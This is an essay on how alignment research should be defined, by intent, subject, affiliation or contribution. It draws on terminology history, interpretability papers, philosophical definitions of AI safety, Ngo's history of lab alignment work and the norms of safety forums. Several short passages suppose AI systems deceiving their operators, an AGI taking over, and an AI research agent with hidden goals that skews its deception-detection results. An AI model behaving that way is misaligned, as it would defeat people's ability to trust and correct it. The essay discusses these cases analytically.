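# How to Define Alignment Research: by Intent, Subject Matter, Affiliation or Contribution

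## What the dispute is about and where the words came from

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend or value. Alignment research is, roughly, the work of making AI systems aligned and finding out whether they are. People who do this research, fund it or count the researchers in it disagree about the limits of the field and about what qualifies a paper as part of it.

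Two experiments illustrate the disagreement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. To find out which parts of the model produce this behavior, the team studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They ran the model on a normal sentence but, for one head at a time, replaced its values with those it had produced for a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" then dropped sharply, the head mattered. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads that together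 identify the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The circuit failed the hardest of the team's own tests, but the task became standard, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it.

All five authors were at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yet researchers in natural language processing had been doing similar work for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks back to 2016. Some of these studies used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a grammatical property from a model's internal values, and in some the researchers then intervened on the model to check the results. By 2019 other studies had linked attention to syntax, using both correlational and causal methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their swapping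 technique generalises a method that Vig and colleagues had brought to language models in 2020. They also chose their task partly because it is linguistically meaningful.

Suppose one of those earlier papers came from researchers who wanted to know how a network keeps track of grammar and weren't thinking about AI catastrophe, while the Redwood team did its work because they were worried about it. The two papers have much the same object and method. Are both alignment research, or one, or neither?

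People define alignment research in four ways. A definition by intent includes work whose goal is to make AI systems aligned, so it includes the Redwood paper and excludes the linguists' paper. A definition by subject matter includes work whose topic or method is on a list or fits a description, regardless of who does it or why, so it probably includes both papers or neither. A definition by affiliation, which people apply more often than they state, includes work whose authors belong to the alignment or AI safety community. A definition by contribution counts work to the extent that it helps make AI systems safe, so classifying the two papers requires asking what people could do with the results.

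The dispute arises partly because, as Ngo (2024) points out in *Defining alignment research*, "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems first and research only by extension. A system's capabilities are what it is able to do, whatever it is trying to do, while its alignment concerns what it is trying to do. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was able to translate but had no disposition to do so on request. It had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. But as the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2026) recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a user who typed a list pairing English words with French ones ("Strawberry" with "Fraise", "Orange" with "Orange"), and then "Apple", could expect "Pomme".

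A research paper has no dispositions, so "alignment research" can only mean research that is related to aligned systems in some way. Its authors may want such systems, study what makes a system aligned, belong to a group known for wanting aligned systems, or produce something that helps bring them about. These are the definitions by intent, subject matter, affiliation and contribution, and the word "alignment" doesn't determine which is right. Neither does the word's history, because people have disagreed from early on about what it means for a system to be aligned.

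### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned" products

The older name was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used it from 2001 for the study of how to make AI systems that can plan and act in the real world, and that benefit people without harming them. This definition was about how the system behaved, and it allowed any method of achieving that behavior.

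The name changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in drafts of MIRI's research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. It is less clear who proposed the new word. One contributor, who was involved on MIRI's side, remembers that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested it to the institute. Another asked Russell at an event, and he said he had not coined the name of the problem. He did use the longer phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, davidad traces the later usage to that essay and also points to a rarely cited 2002 paper on "value alignment".

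Russell and MIRI turned out to mean different things by "alignment". Russell's phrase, "value alignment", referred to the match between an AI's preferences and those of people. MIRI deliberately left out "value" so that nobody would mistake learning human values for the whole problem. It kept using "alignment" for the technical work of getting good results from powerful AI, including work that limits what a system can do. For example, a method that keeps an AI excellent at engineering but too poor at understanding people to think of deceiving its operators is alignment work in MIRI's sense, even though it does nothing to improve the AI's goals.

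Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave "alignment" a narrower meaning. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He meant this to describe only the AI's motives. An AI that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them is aligned even if the owner prefers oranges. Teaching it more about the owner's tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He also excluded putting an AI in a secure box, because a box limits what an AI with bad motives can do but doesn't prevent the bad motives. Christiano later called his definition "intent alignment", including in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

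An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its user or designer wants. It has value alignment if what it pursues matches what people value, even where nobody has given it instructions. It has outcome alignment, the sense closest to MIRI's, if running it actually leads to good results. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who thinks "AI alignment" is a good term for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI but acknowledges that it clashes with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

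The scope of the field depends a good deal on which definition one uses. On Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, Yudkowsky described alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI such that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". In the replies to *A note on terminology* (2023), Christiano called this definition extremely bad. He argued that it would include pretty much everyone's work, since a lot of people in AI think their work helps AI to produce good outcomes. AI ethics would count if it helps, and so would capabilities research if more capable systems turn out better for the world. His opponent in the thread replied that the broad usage was older, and Christiano conceded that the Arbital page came before his own use of the term. This does little to weaken his objection, because the age of a usage shows what people meant by the word but doesn't make such a broad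 definition more useful.

Meanwhile, the broader label "AI safety" caught on around 2015. Krueger (2026), in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, sees it as an effort to make concern about human extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly worked, but it diluted the term, and people who meant extinction began to say "existential safety". Others disliked "safety" for a different reason. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* objects that the word suggests a harmless but useless AI would be a victory. By 2021, when Krueger wrote his doctoral thesis, "AI alignment" had become the more popular term and the one more specific to existential danger. Since then the two terms have more or less changed places. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person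 might have said the reverse five years earlier. Krueger is describing the history of his own community, and one reply to the 2023 note disputes part of that history, that "alignment" was a new name for a community that already existed.

Language models explain much of the reversal. GPT-3 had the abilities of a product but didn't behave like one, and alignment techniques fixed that. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers discussed whether Codex, their model for writing program code, was misaligned with its users. In 2022 they presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, as better aligned with what users intend. A company could now describe a product as "aligned". Krueger observes that many researchers came to use "alignment" to mean simply getting language models to do what we want, which is different from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a model can also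 fail because it doesn't know how.

A contributor to the forum discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* rejects the new usage, maintaining that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better is capability work, not alignment. This objection seems too broad under Christiano's definition. If the model could already do the tasks, as Krueger says, then training it to do them on request changed something closer to motive than to ability. The objection is stronger if "alignment" means preventing a catastrophe, since an obedient chatbot may do little to prevent one.

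People could also agree that a model should be "aligned" without settling what to train into it. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares how different groups turned the idea into data. Researchers at Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what those words meant. The Google team behind the chatbot LaMDA wrote detailed guidelines and took its notion of safety from the company's AI principles. The paper compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term without a fixed referent that different groups give their own meanings.

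Krueger writes that before "alignment" became mainstream, people often used it to name the community in which the term originated, the problem that motivated that community, and any technical work related to keeping AI from destroying humanity. *A note on terminology* also lists a community as one of the word's three common meanings. So a person who asks whether a paper "is alignment" may be asking what it is about, what it is good for or who wrote it, and may not realize which.

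### The kinds of research in question

The same few lines of work come up repeatedly in these arguments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. InstructGPT was trained this way. The method is limited because people can only reward what they can judge. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided, for instance by having another model point out errors to the human judge.

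Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed agents, which its practitioners pursue as a basis for alignment. The work need not involve any existing AI system. It is mainly MIRI's line of work, and the institute added the phrase to the title of its 2014 agenda when it rewrote the document in 2017.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models and why they produce their outputs. Both papers in the opening case are interpretability papers. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causal mechanisms inside a model, as Wang and colleagues did. Chris Olah coined the phrase and first used it publicly in 2020. It is also the name of a particular research community, which is one reason the status of interpretability research is hard to settle.

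### What hangs on the label

The definition of alignment most directly affects funding. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a call for funding applications, offered support for work "which advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". Applicants therefore had to know what he meant by alignment. In this document he meant building AI systems that robustly advance human interests, which is much broader than his 2018 definition. He expected the money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or to people with unusual backgrounds, though he promised not to dismiss a project for being too traditional. A conventional language-processing group with an excellent study of syntax might reasonably have been unsure whether to apply.

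Labels also bring researchers colleagues and attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the financial and social context of their field now gives language-processing researchers an incentive to call their work "mechanistic", in a sense broad enough to cover all of interpretability. Workshops and forums also form around such labels, and their organizers have to decide whom to invite and what to accept. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, has had "alignment" in its name since July 2018.

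Headcounts depend just as much on the definition. Comparing the number of alignment researchers with the number of capabilities researchers requires deciding where to put a team that trains a chatbot to follow instructions. Companies employ many such people, so that decision can change the ratio a lot. The definition can matter even more for publication. Some people who fear a catastrophe want researchers to do less capabilities work and to publish less, so whether a result counts as alignment or capabilities may determine whether researchers feel free to release it.

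Krueger thinks the main confusions around the word "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. When a company says its model is aligned, he argues, it means that the model seems aligned to the company. Whether anyone can tell if a model is aligned is a separate and perhaps harder question, which he calls the assurance problem. If he is right, the term "alignment research" may mislead in the same way. A company that counts all its work on instruction-following as alignment can report a large effort to prevent catastrophe, even if hardly any of its staff work on how a catastrophe would happen.

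## Defining the field by what the researcher is trying to do

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed a definition in *Defining alignment research*, and one reader replied with a simpler one. The reader defined alignment research as research whose goals are primarily about how to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research as research whose goals are primarily about how to make them more capable. The topic, method and results don't matter, so the Redwood paper counts as alignment research but the linguists' study of grammar doesn't.

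The reader gave two main reasons for defining the field by researchers' goals. First, goals are easier to judge than effects. People usually state their motives, and researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than they can predict the long-run effects of their work. Second, the reader wanted to advise people on how to make the world better, not to decide which research to publish or restrict. On this view, many people now think about how to design a training run that will produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the thinking people do). They should instead consider what would happen if their colleagues succeeded and applied standard alignment techniques to the result. Whether someone moves from scalable oversight to agent foundations matters much less, and the reader thought such a move might even do harm.

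Ngo's definition, which is based on the kind of research, does favor switching from scalable oversight to agent foundations. He answered that the reader's definition might favor it too, because scalable oversight will probably advance capabilities more than agent foundations will. Someone who hated the idea of making AI more capable would therefore have a reason to switch.

Defining alignment research by intent is useful for giving advice, because people can choose what to aim at but not whether they succeed. The definition also sensibly includes research that fails. A trial of a cancer drug that turns out not to work is still cancer research, and a failed attempt to detect deception in language models should likewise count as alignment research.

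### Whose goals count

"Goals" is ambiguous, though. It can mean the researcher's motive for doing the work, the aim the paper states for the project, or the purpose of the company or foundation that funds the project. *What just happened?*, Ngo's 2026 critical history of alignment research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, describes several episodes in which these differed.

One of them is WebGPT, a system that let OpenAI's GPT models browse the internet. John Schulman was working on it in 2021, the year Ngo joined OpenAI. Ngo remembers him giving reasons to think of it as an alignment project, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. These reasons were apparently enough to bring in several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Some of the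 researchers wanted to make AI safer and had a rationale for how WebGPT would help, but the project also gave OpenAI the basis of a product that grew faster than any before it.

The early work on RLHF has a similar history. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight in about 2018, and they justified their work on RLHF as a first step towards it. Ngo thinks their engineering differed very little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done. Christiano has since defended the work in writing, playing down the importance of RLHF to ChatGPT. Even if he is right, an observer could hardly have inferred his motives from the papers.

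Anthropic's first paper gives the problem of technical AI alignment as its motivation, and training a language agent to be helpful, honest and harmless as its specific goal. Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing such agents in order to have something to align, rather than making existing agents more honest or harmless. He says he doesn't know which of them sincerely thought they were advancing alignment more than capabilities and which were rationalizing the construction of the most capable AI they could build. If personal motive decides, the same paper might be alignment research for one author and capabilities research for another. The employer's purpose is no easier to establish, because Anthropic's staff sometimes explain their work as promoting alignment and sometimes as beating OpenAI or China.

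These cases weaken the claim that motives are easy to judge, because people's statements about their motives are sometimes unreliable. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would be good for safety because it would help prevent a "compute overhang". This is a stock of chips that a later advance in algorithms could put to use, suddenly making AI much more powerful. Ngo took the argument at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock. He now thinks Altman was lying about his motives.

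Researchers may not know their own motives either. One commenter on Ngo's history thinks that people seldom take work they believe is harmful for the sake of money or status. Usually their beliefs shift until the attractive job seems acceptable or even helpful, and intelligent people are just as vulnerable because they think of more intelligent justifications. A researcher in this position could answer a question about motives honestly and still be wrong. Researchers also face some pressure to give a flattering answer. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue about "alignment" and "capabilities" are often really asking whether someone is a good person for doing the research.

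A project's stated aim is at least easy to check, because it is in the paper, but researchers can supply one just by adding a paragraph to the introduction.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition of AI safety, a wider field than alignment, based on the aims of projects rather than the motives of people. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes, for example, methods for hiding a watermark in AI-written text to discourage plagiarism, even though a watermark doesn't change a model's motives. The definition also makes no distinction between kinds of harm, so a study of racial bias in a model belongs to the field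 as much as a study of how AI might kill everyone.

The definition excludes some work on the ethics of AI. Research on who may legitimately hold power over AI is not naturally about reducing harm. Proposals for accountability are mostly meant to bring justice to people whom AI has already harmed. Some researchers try to explain automated decisions to the people they disadvantage, for instance by telling a rejected applicant what would have changed the result. This may help the applicant without helping anyone improve the system. Research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation is also outside the field, because it aims to create a benefit rather than reduce harm.

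Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but they argue that in practice these researchers often apply one of two narrower ideas. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Their evidence includes the AI Alignment Forum's account of why it exists and Ngo's 2020 introduction to the subject, both of which start from the danger that powerful AI poses to humanity. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. This must mean that safety engineering has distinctive methods and that work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies them. If it meant only that both fields try to reduce harm, it would be the same as the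 Safety Conception.

To choose between the three, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. This approach, called conceptual engineering in philosophy, requires saying what the concept is for, and they name two purposes.

The first task of a definition is to explain why the central research programs of AI safety belong to one field. Under the Safety Conception, a philosophical argument about whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power belongs with a technique for detecting unusual inputs to a model because both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception explains the field's unity less well because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and questions such as how to interpret a model or defend it against attack have no special connection to catastrophe. It also hides common causes. For example, a language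 model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out the argument about seeking power because engineering methods are not the best way to approach that question.

The second purpose is to help reduce the harm that AI causes, which a concept can do only indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult. *What Is AI Safety?* compares three imaginary research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks projects by their expected contribution to preventing or mitigating harm from AI. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harms from future systems count, and in the "Engineering Scenario", every harm counts but researchers have to use engineering methods. Each restriction lowers the ranking of some projects that might have done a lot of good,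 so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect both of these communities to be less effective than the first.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue against the Catastrophic Scenario in particular. Technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. Justifying such work by its effect on future catastrophes requires a further premise, that the lessons will carry over to later systems. Two papers could report similar experiments while only one includes this premise, and researchers who include it will tend to hold the Catastrophic Conception already. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. They also fear that companies could talk about the safety of future systems while resisting effective regulation.

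One worry is that a community with such broad interests would neglect the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would put work on catastrophes first whenever that work had more merit as a way of reducing harm, but not automatically. They suspect that it does not have more merit. Readers who think extinction is likely will disagree, but they could still accept this method of ranking research. In practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues and AI companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams.

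Their second argument has a gap. The definition depends on researchers' aims, but people in the Safe Scenario rank projects by expected contribution. Suppose the linguists' study of grammar turned out to be the most promising basis for detecting deception in language models. It would rank near the top, but it would fall outside the field because the linguists did not aim to prevent harm. A sincere but hopeless safety project would belong to the field and rank at the bottom. It is consistent to use aims to decide what belongs to the field and expected contribution to decide what comes first, but the Safe Scenario supports only the second. The complaint about gatekeeping also applies to a definition based on aims, because two papers could report the same experiments while only one mentions reducing harm.

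Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that no other conception could do better, because a narrower one would separate related lines of research, and a broader one would let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm and have nothing to unify them. But a definition by contribution is neither narrower nor broader than theirs, since it would include the linguists and exclude the hopeless project. The work it includes would be unified by helping to reduce harm.

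They might answer that "aimed at" doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. They write that much philosophical work on AI can be "understood as aimed at harm reduction", and they attribute the aim of reducing future harm to most mechanistic interpretability without asking individual researchers why they do it. On that reading, the linguists' paper might count as AI safety after all. But the definition would then have little to do with intent and would come close to classifying work by what it is good for.

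*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of safety has spread, rather than defending a definition of it. "Concept creep" is a term from psychology for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant deliberate and repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones, and later came to include unintended slights and the behavior of adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from the usual engineering meaning of safety, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in discussions of AI the word has since spread outwards to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is progress on the whole.

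This history is compatible with the one in *What Is AI Safety?* because the two trace different terms. *What Is AI Safety?* traces the phrase "AI safety", and holds that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase and that bias is the neglected topic. Fearnley and Habli trace the much older word "safety", and treat bias and extinction as recent additions. More importantly, the engineering sense of safety describes a system by the risk it poses, so a definition of the field based on it would not need to mention anyone's aims.

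### Curiosity, training runs and automated researchers

Ngo tested the reader's definition on someone whose goal is simply to understand how neural networks work. That goal is not primarily about making AIs aligned. People in the alignment community tend to expect such research to help alignment more than capabilities, but that expectation is not part of the goal for many interpretability researchers. The same is true of people in agent foundations who want to understand how agency works.

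The reader accepted that such a person is doing basic science rather than alignment or capabilities research. The reader thought this was fine, but that switching to alignment would be better. The person could switch and still study neural networks, with the aim of finding out how an AGI trained with RLHF might behave if it had a real opportunity to take over.

This answer is coherent, but it excludes much of the work that people in the field rely on, and it makes it impossible to tell from a paper alone whether the paper qualifies. Ngo pointed out that somebody could read everything the interpretability researcher Chris Olah has written and still not know whether he does alignment research. Ngo feared that people would settle such questions by asking who belongs to the community.

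Ngo's other test case was a person who designs a training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so that researchers can study it and make progress on alignment. He admitted that this seems odd but was willing to bet that some of the people who scale up models at Anthropic think this way. The reader's definition would count their training runs as alignment research because their primary goal is alignment.

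The case has a historical basis at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. He justified this in significant part by saying that it would help alignment research. In 2019, he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values. Irving remembers struggling to get language models to follow instructions and then deciding to make the models stronger. According to *What just happened?*, Irving supported the strategy within OpenAI and Christiano opposed it, although both wanted aligned AI.

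Training runs can be excluded from alignment research by considering only the researcher's immediate goal. By that standard, people who spend the day working out how to make a model more capable are doing capabilities research, whatever they hope will come of it. This fits the reader's talk of what people wake up thinking about, but not the advice to the curious scientist. The scientist's immediate goal is still to understand a neural network, and the work becomes alignment research because of what the understanding is for. If a further purpose can turn the study of neural networks into alignment research, it is hard to see why it can't do the same for a training run.

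A better fix would be to count a further purpose only if it changes the work. The scientist who worries about takeover will put the model in situations that a merely curious colleague would not think of, but the team that trains a frontier model for the sake of alignment may do exactly what a team that wanted to sell it would do. Ngo's remark about RLHF is damaging for the same reason. If the engineers' concern for alignment hardly affected what they built, it is a poor reason to classify the work differently. The drawback of this fix is that an outsider has to compare the work with what someone with other motives would have done, which is harder than reading a statement of aims.

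When AI agents do research, the question of whose goals count takes a new form. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* explains the case for automating alignment research. If large amounts of fast, high-quality AI labor speed up capabilities research and nobody can use it for safety, safety research will fall behind because it will have to wait for people. According to Ngo, Anthropic has pushed hard toward automated alignment research over the past year.

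Suppose an AI agent runs experiments on how to detect deception in another model. The person who assigned the task wanted to make AI safer, the company also wants a better product, and the agent may or may not have goals of its own. The project's aim is the easiest basis for classifying the work, because one can read it in the assignment. The agent's own intent is the hardest, because alignment researchers are still trying to find out whether an AI is really trying to do what people want. Anyone who could confirm that the agent sincerely aimed at alignment would already have solved much of that problem. The experiments can be classified without confirming the agent's intent, but people need some assurance about it before they trust the results, since an agent with other goals might have reason to get them wrong.

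Building the agent is a separate matter, and it raises the training-run problem again. Ngo thinks that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. If companies had been automating alignment research a few years ago, he can easily imagine that they would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Defenders of automating alignment research point to scenarios in which the two skills diverge. Their purpose may be sincere, but under the repaired definition it would have to show up in what they train the model to do.

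### Whether motive predicts useful work

Motive could still be a good way to choose researchers, even if it is a poor way to classify papers. Ngo and a commenter on his 2024 post disagreed about this. Ngo would much rather have an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by neural networks but doesn't think much about alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds neural networks rather dull. The commenter would hire the second person.

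Citing Newton and Darwin, Ngo says he thinks intense interest in a subject is among the best predictors of important breakthroughs. People who care about alignment may choose more relevant problems, but he considers that effect less important. His examples show that fascination can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, because the fascinated people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Newton and Darwin also weren't trying to prevent a particular disaster, perhaps within a few years, and a great discovery about neural networks might not help prevent one.

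The commenter's example was Sam Marks, who works on making interpretability techniques useful. The commenter thought Marks gets more leverage than most interpretability researchers because he tries to be useful. Marks is only one example, and the commenter noted that he builds on results from researchers who did not start from a practical goal, which seems to be an argument for having both kinds of people. Ngo granted that people who care about alignment have tended to choose more valuable directions, such as mechanistic interpretability rather than shallower ways of interpreting models. But he thought one could get most of this benefit by favoring principled research directly, without asking about motives.

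Ngo's *What just happened?* reports that at all three companies, people who called themselves alignment researchers first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. At DeepMind, Irving helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presents the chatbot as an improvement in alignment, and the work was important for Gemini, the company's later line of products. This is not what one would expect if concern about AI risk reliably led people to work that helps safety more than capabilities. But Ngo is a participant writing a polemic, and he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also can't show what difference the concern made, because he has no comparison group of people without it in the same jobs.

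In some cases, however, motive did affect what researchers did, mostly by leading them to withhold work. MIRI kept its research private by default because it worried about helping capabilities. Janus, an independent researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) more than a year before it became widely known, and Ngo understands that she chose not to publicize it for the same reason. A commenter on his essay describes a small research group that discussed several obvious ways to get more out of language models in early 2023, wrote up none of them and continued working on theory. The group had trouble keeping its people and getting funding. A classification of published papers would not record these decisions. Ngo observes that the people who made such sacrifices were outsiders with few resources, which suggests that good intentions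 have more influence when they don't conflict with an employer's interests.

In 2024 Ngo wanted people to judge the research and not the motives behind it, but he now thinks that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. To judge integrity, he would rather look at whether a person has stood up to the powerful when few others did than at whether they care about the right cause. He thinks the alignment community has too often taken altruism as a sign that someone can be trusted.

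## Defining the field by who belongs to it

An outsider who can't establish a researcher's motives can usually find out where the researcher works and who paid for the research. A definition by affiliation relies on these facts, much as some people use "mechanistic interpretability" for the work of one particular circle. Hardly anyone defends this definition openly, since it implies that an experiment could stop counting as alignment research when its author changes jobs. But people who compile reviews, run forums and send out invitations often have to make quick decisions about work they can't assess in detail, and in practice they give membership considerable weight.

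### Where membership decides

Reviews written for donors often cover the field one organization at a time, because donors give to organizations. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which two people compiled as a side project, shows how this can affect what gets counted. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to transform society.) Their rule was to include research "motivated by, and substantively informing" the challenge of making such AI safe, which didn't depend on who employed the researchers. But they tried to be comprehensive only for formal research produced between 2016 and 2020 by 17 organizations with a declared interest in safety, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. This came to about 360 items. They also included about 570 items from other organizations, earlier years or less formal formats, but their coverage of these had many gaps.

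A commenter named Jacob noticed that the database included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, but omitted another paper from the same year that had the same first author and four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. They found the most papers per hour by asking safety organizations what they had produced and by checking the references in review articles.

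Jacob also asked for papers from Zico Kolter's research group on proving that a neural network resists small changes to its input. The compiler added them but expected to drop them at the next review because the compiler considered them too concerned with near-term problems. Jacob pointed out that about half the DeepMind papers would then have to be dropped too, since they covered nearly the same topics and some built on the Kolter group's work. The compiler agreed. So the compilers were willing to apply their rule evenly, but affiliation had already determined which papers they looked at.

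The choice of organizations also affected the apparent trend. Technical papers from the 17 organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop of almost a third. Across all organizations, they fell from 92 to 82, or about a ninth. The compilers couldn't explain the drop and warned against reading much into it.

In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research defined the field by intent, covering work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". The reviewers processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, regardless of who wrote it. But they also processed every post on the AI Alignment Forum, and the forum's members had helped select those posts.

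The forum explains its rules in a list of frequently asked questions, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* In 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong, a larger forum run by the same team. According to the list, the bar for membership "is higher than working on AI Alignment professionally", and the team is likely to offer membership only after several members are excited about a person's work. The forum accepts that non-members may do excellent alignment research, and it publishes some of their posts, which members and moderators select. Its rules therefore don't quite define the field by affiliation.

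One researcher, who co-wrote a review of interpretability research that appeared on the Alignment Forum, applied for membership three times and got an answer only through a personal connection. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a member of the forum's team apologized for the confusion and explained that the team treats applications as information for later rounds of invitations. The team "basically never" invites anyone in whom it doesn't have "a lot of trust", and it also wants a long record of good contributions. When the team set up the forum, almost all the researchers it consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one.

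The applicant accepted the high bar but worried that the forum would look like an "old boys' club", since outsiders had no acceptance rate or examples to go by. The team member answered that closed discussion is normal in academia and that the forum had made more of the field's discussion public. But the applicant pointed out that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into one than to get a post onto the forum. Large machine-learning conferences also usually hide authors' names from reviewers, which gives a stranger's paper a better chance of a fair reading.

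Membership also affects invitations and hiring. The *Membership Application* for CAISH, a Cambridge group, promises members priority invitations to a winter workshop and contact with past members at DeepMind, Redwood and elsewhere. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair found it much easier to consider people he already knew for his new team, because he had to vet everyone else from scratch.

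### Why a community's judgement might be worth having

Members of a research community know things that their papers leave out. Alignment researchers have argued for years about how AI might cause a catastrophe, so they may notice when an experiment depends on an undefended assumption about future systems. They know which ideas their colleagues tried and abandoned, and sometimes which results those colleagues withheld. They have also developed habits of criticism. As reasons for vetting people so heavily, the Alignment Forum cites the technical and conceptual background its researchers share and the norms that make collaboration work.

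A community can also judge work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can produce a detailed discussion much sooner, which is a serious advantage for people who expect AI to surpass them within a few years.

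Membership is easy to observe and fairly hard to fake, because building a record that critical colleagues respect takes years. It also used to be good evidence of sincerity. According to Krueger, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, so people who worked on it risked their reputations. But applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and membership is now weaker evidence of sincerity.

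All of this supports using membership as evidence about a piece of work, but not as a definition of the field. Similarly, a physics degree is evidence that someone can do physics, but we don't define physics as whatever people with physics degrees do.

### What studies of the community have found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people build and maintain the AI safety community by examining four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that several groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups had overlapping interests in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and threats to human survival.

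The paper illustrates this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and online forums, and decides on a career reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers from the same forums on how to make such models safer, so the concern, the career and the research all come from one network. Ahmed and colleagues think that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused in this way, and that nobody can properly evaluate the claims without understanding the culture.

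This account of how people come to belong is plausible, but it doesn't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth and largely left aside parallel ones, such as AI ethics. Doctoral students in physics also get their research problems, reading and often jobs from the same small group of people. A belief can also be true even if people acquired it from their friends.

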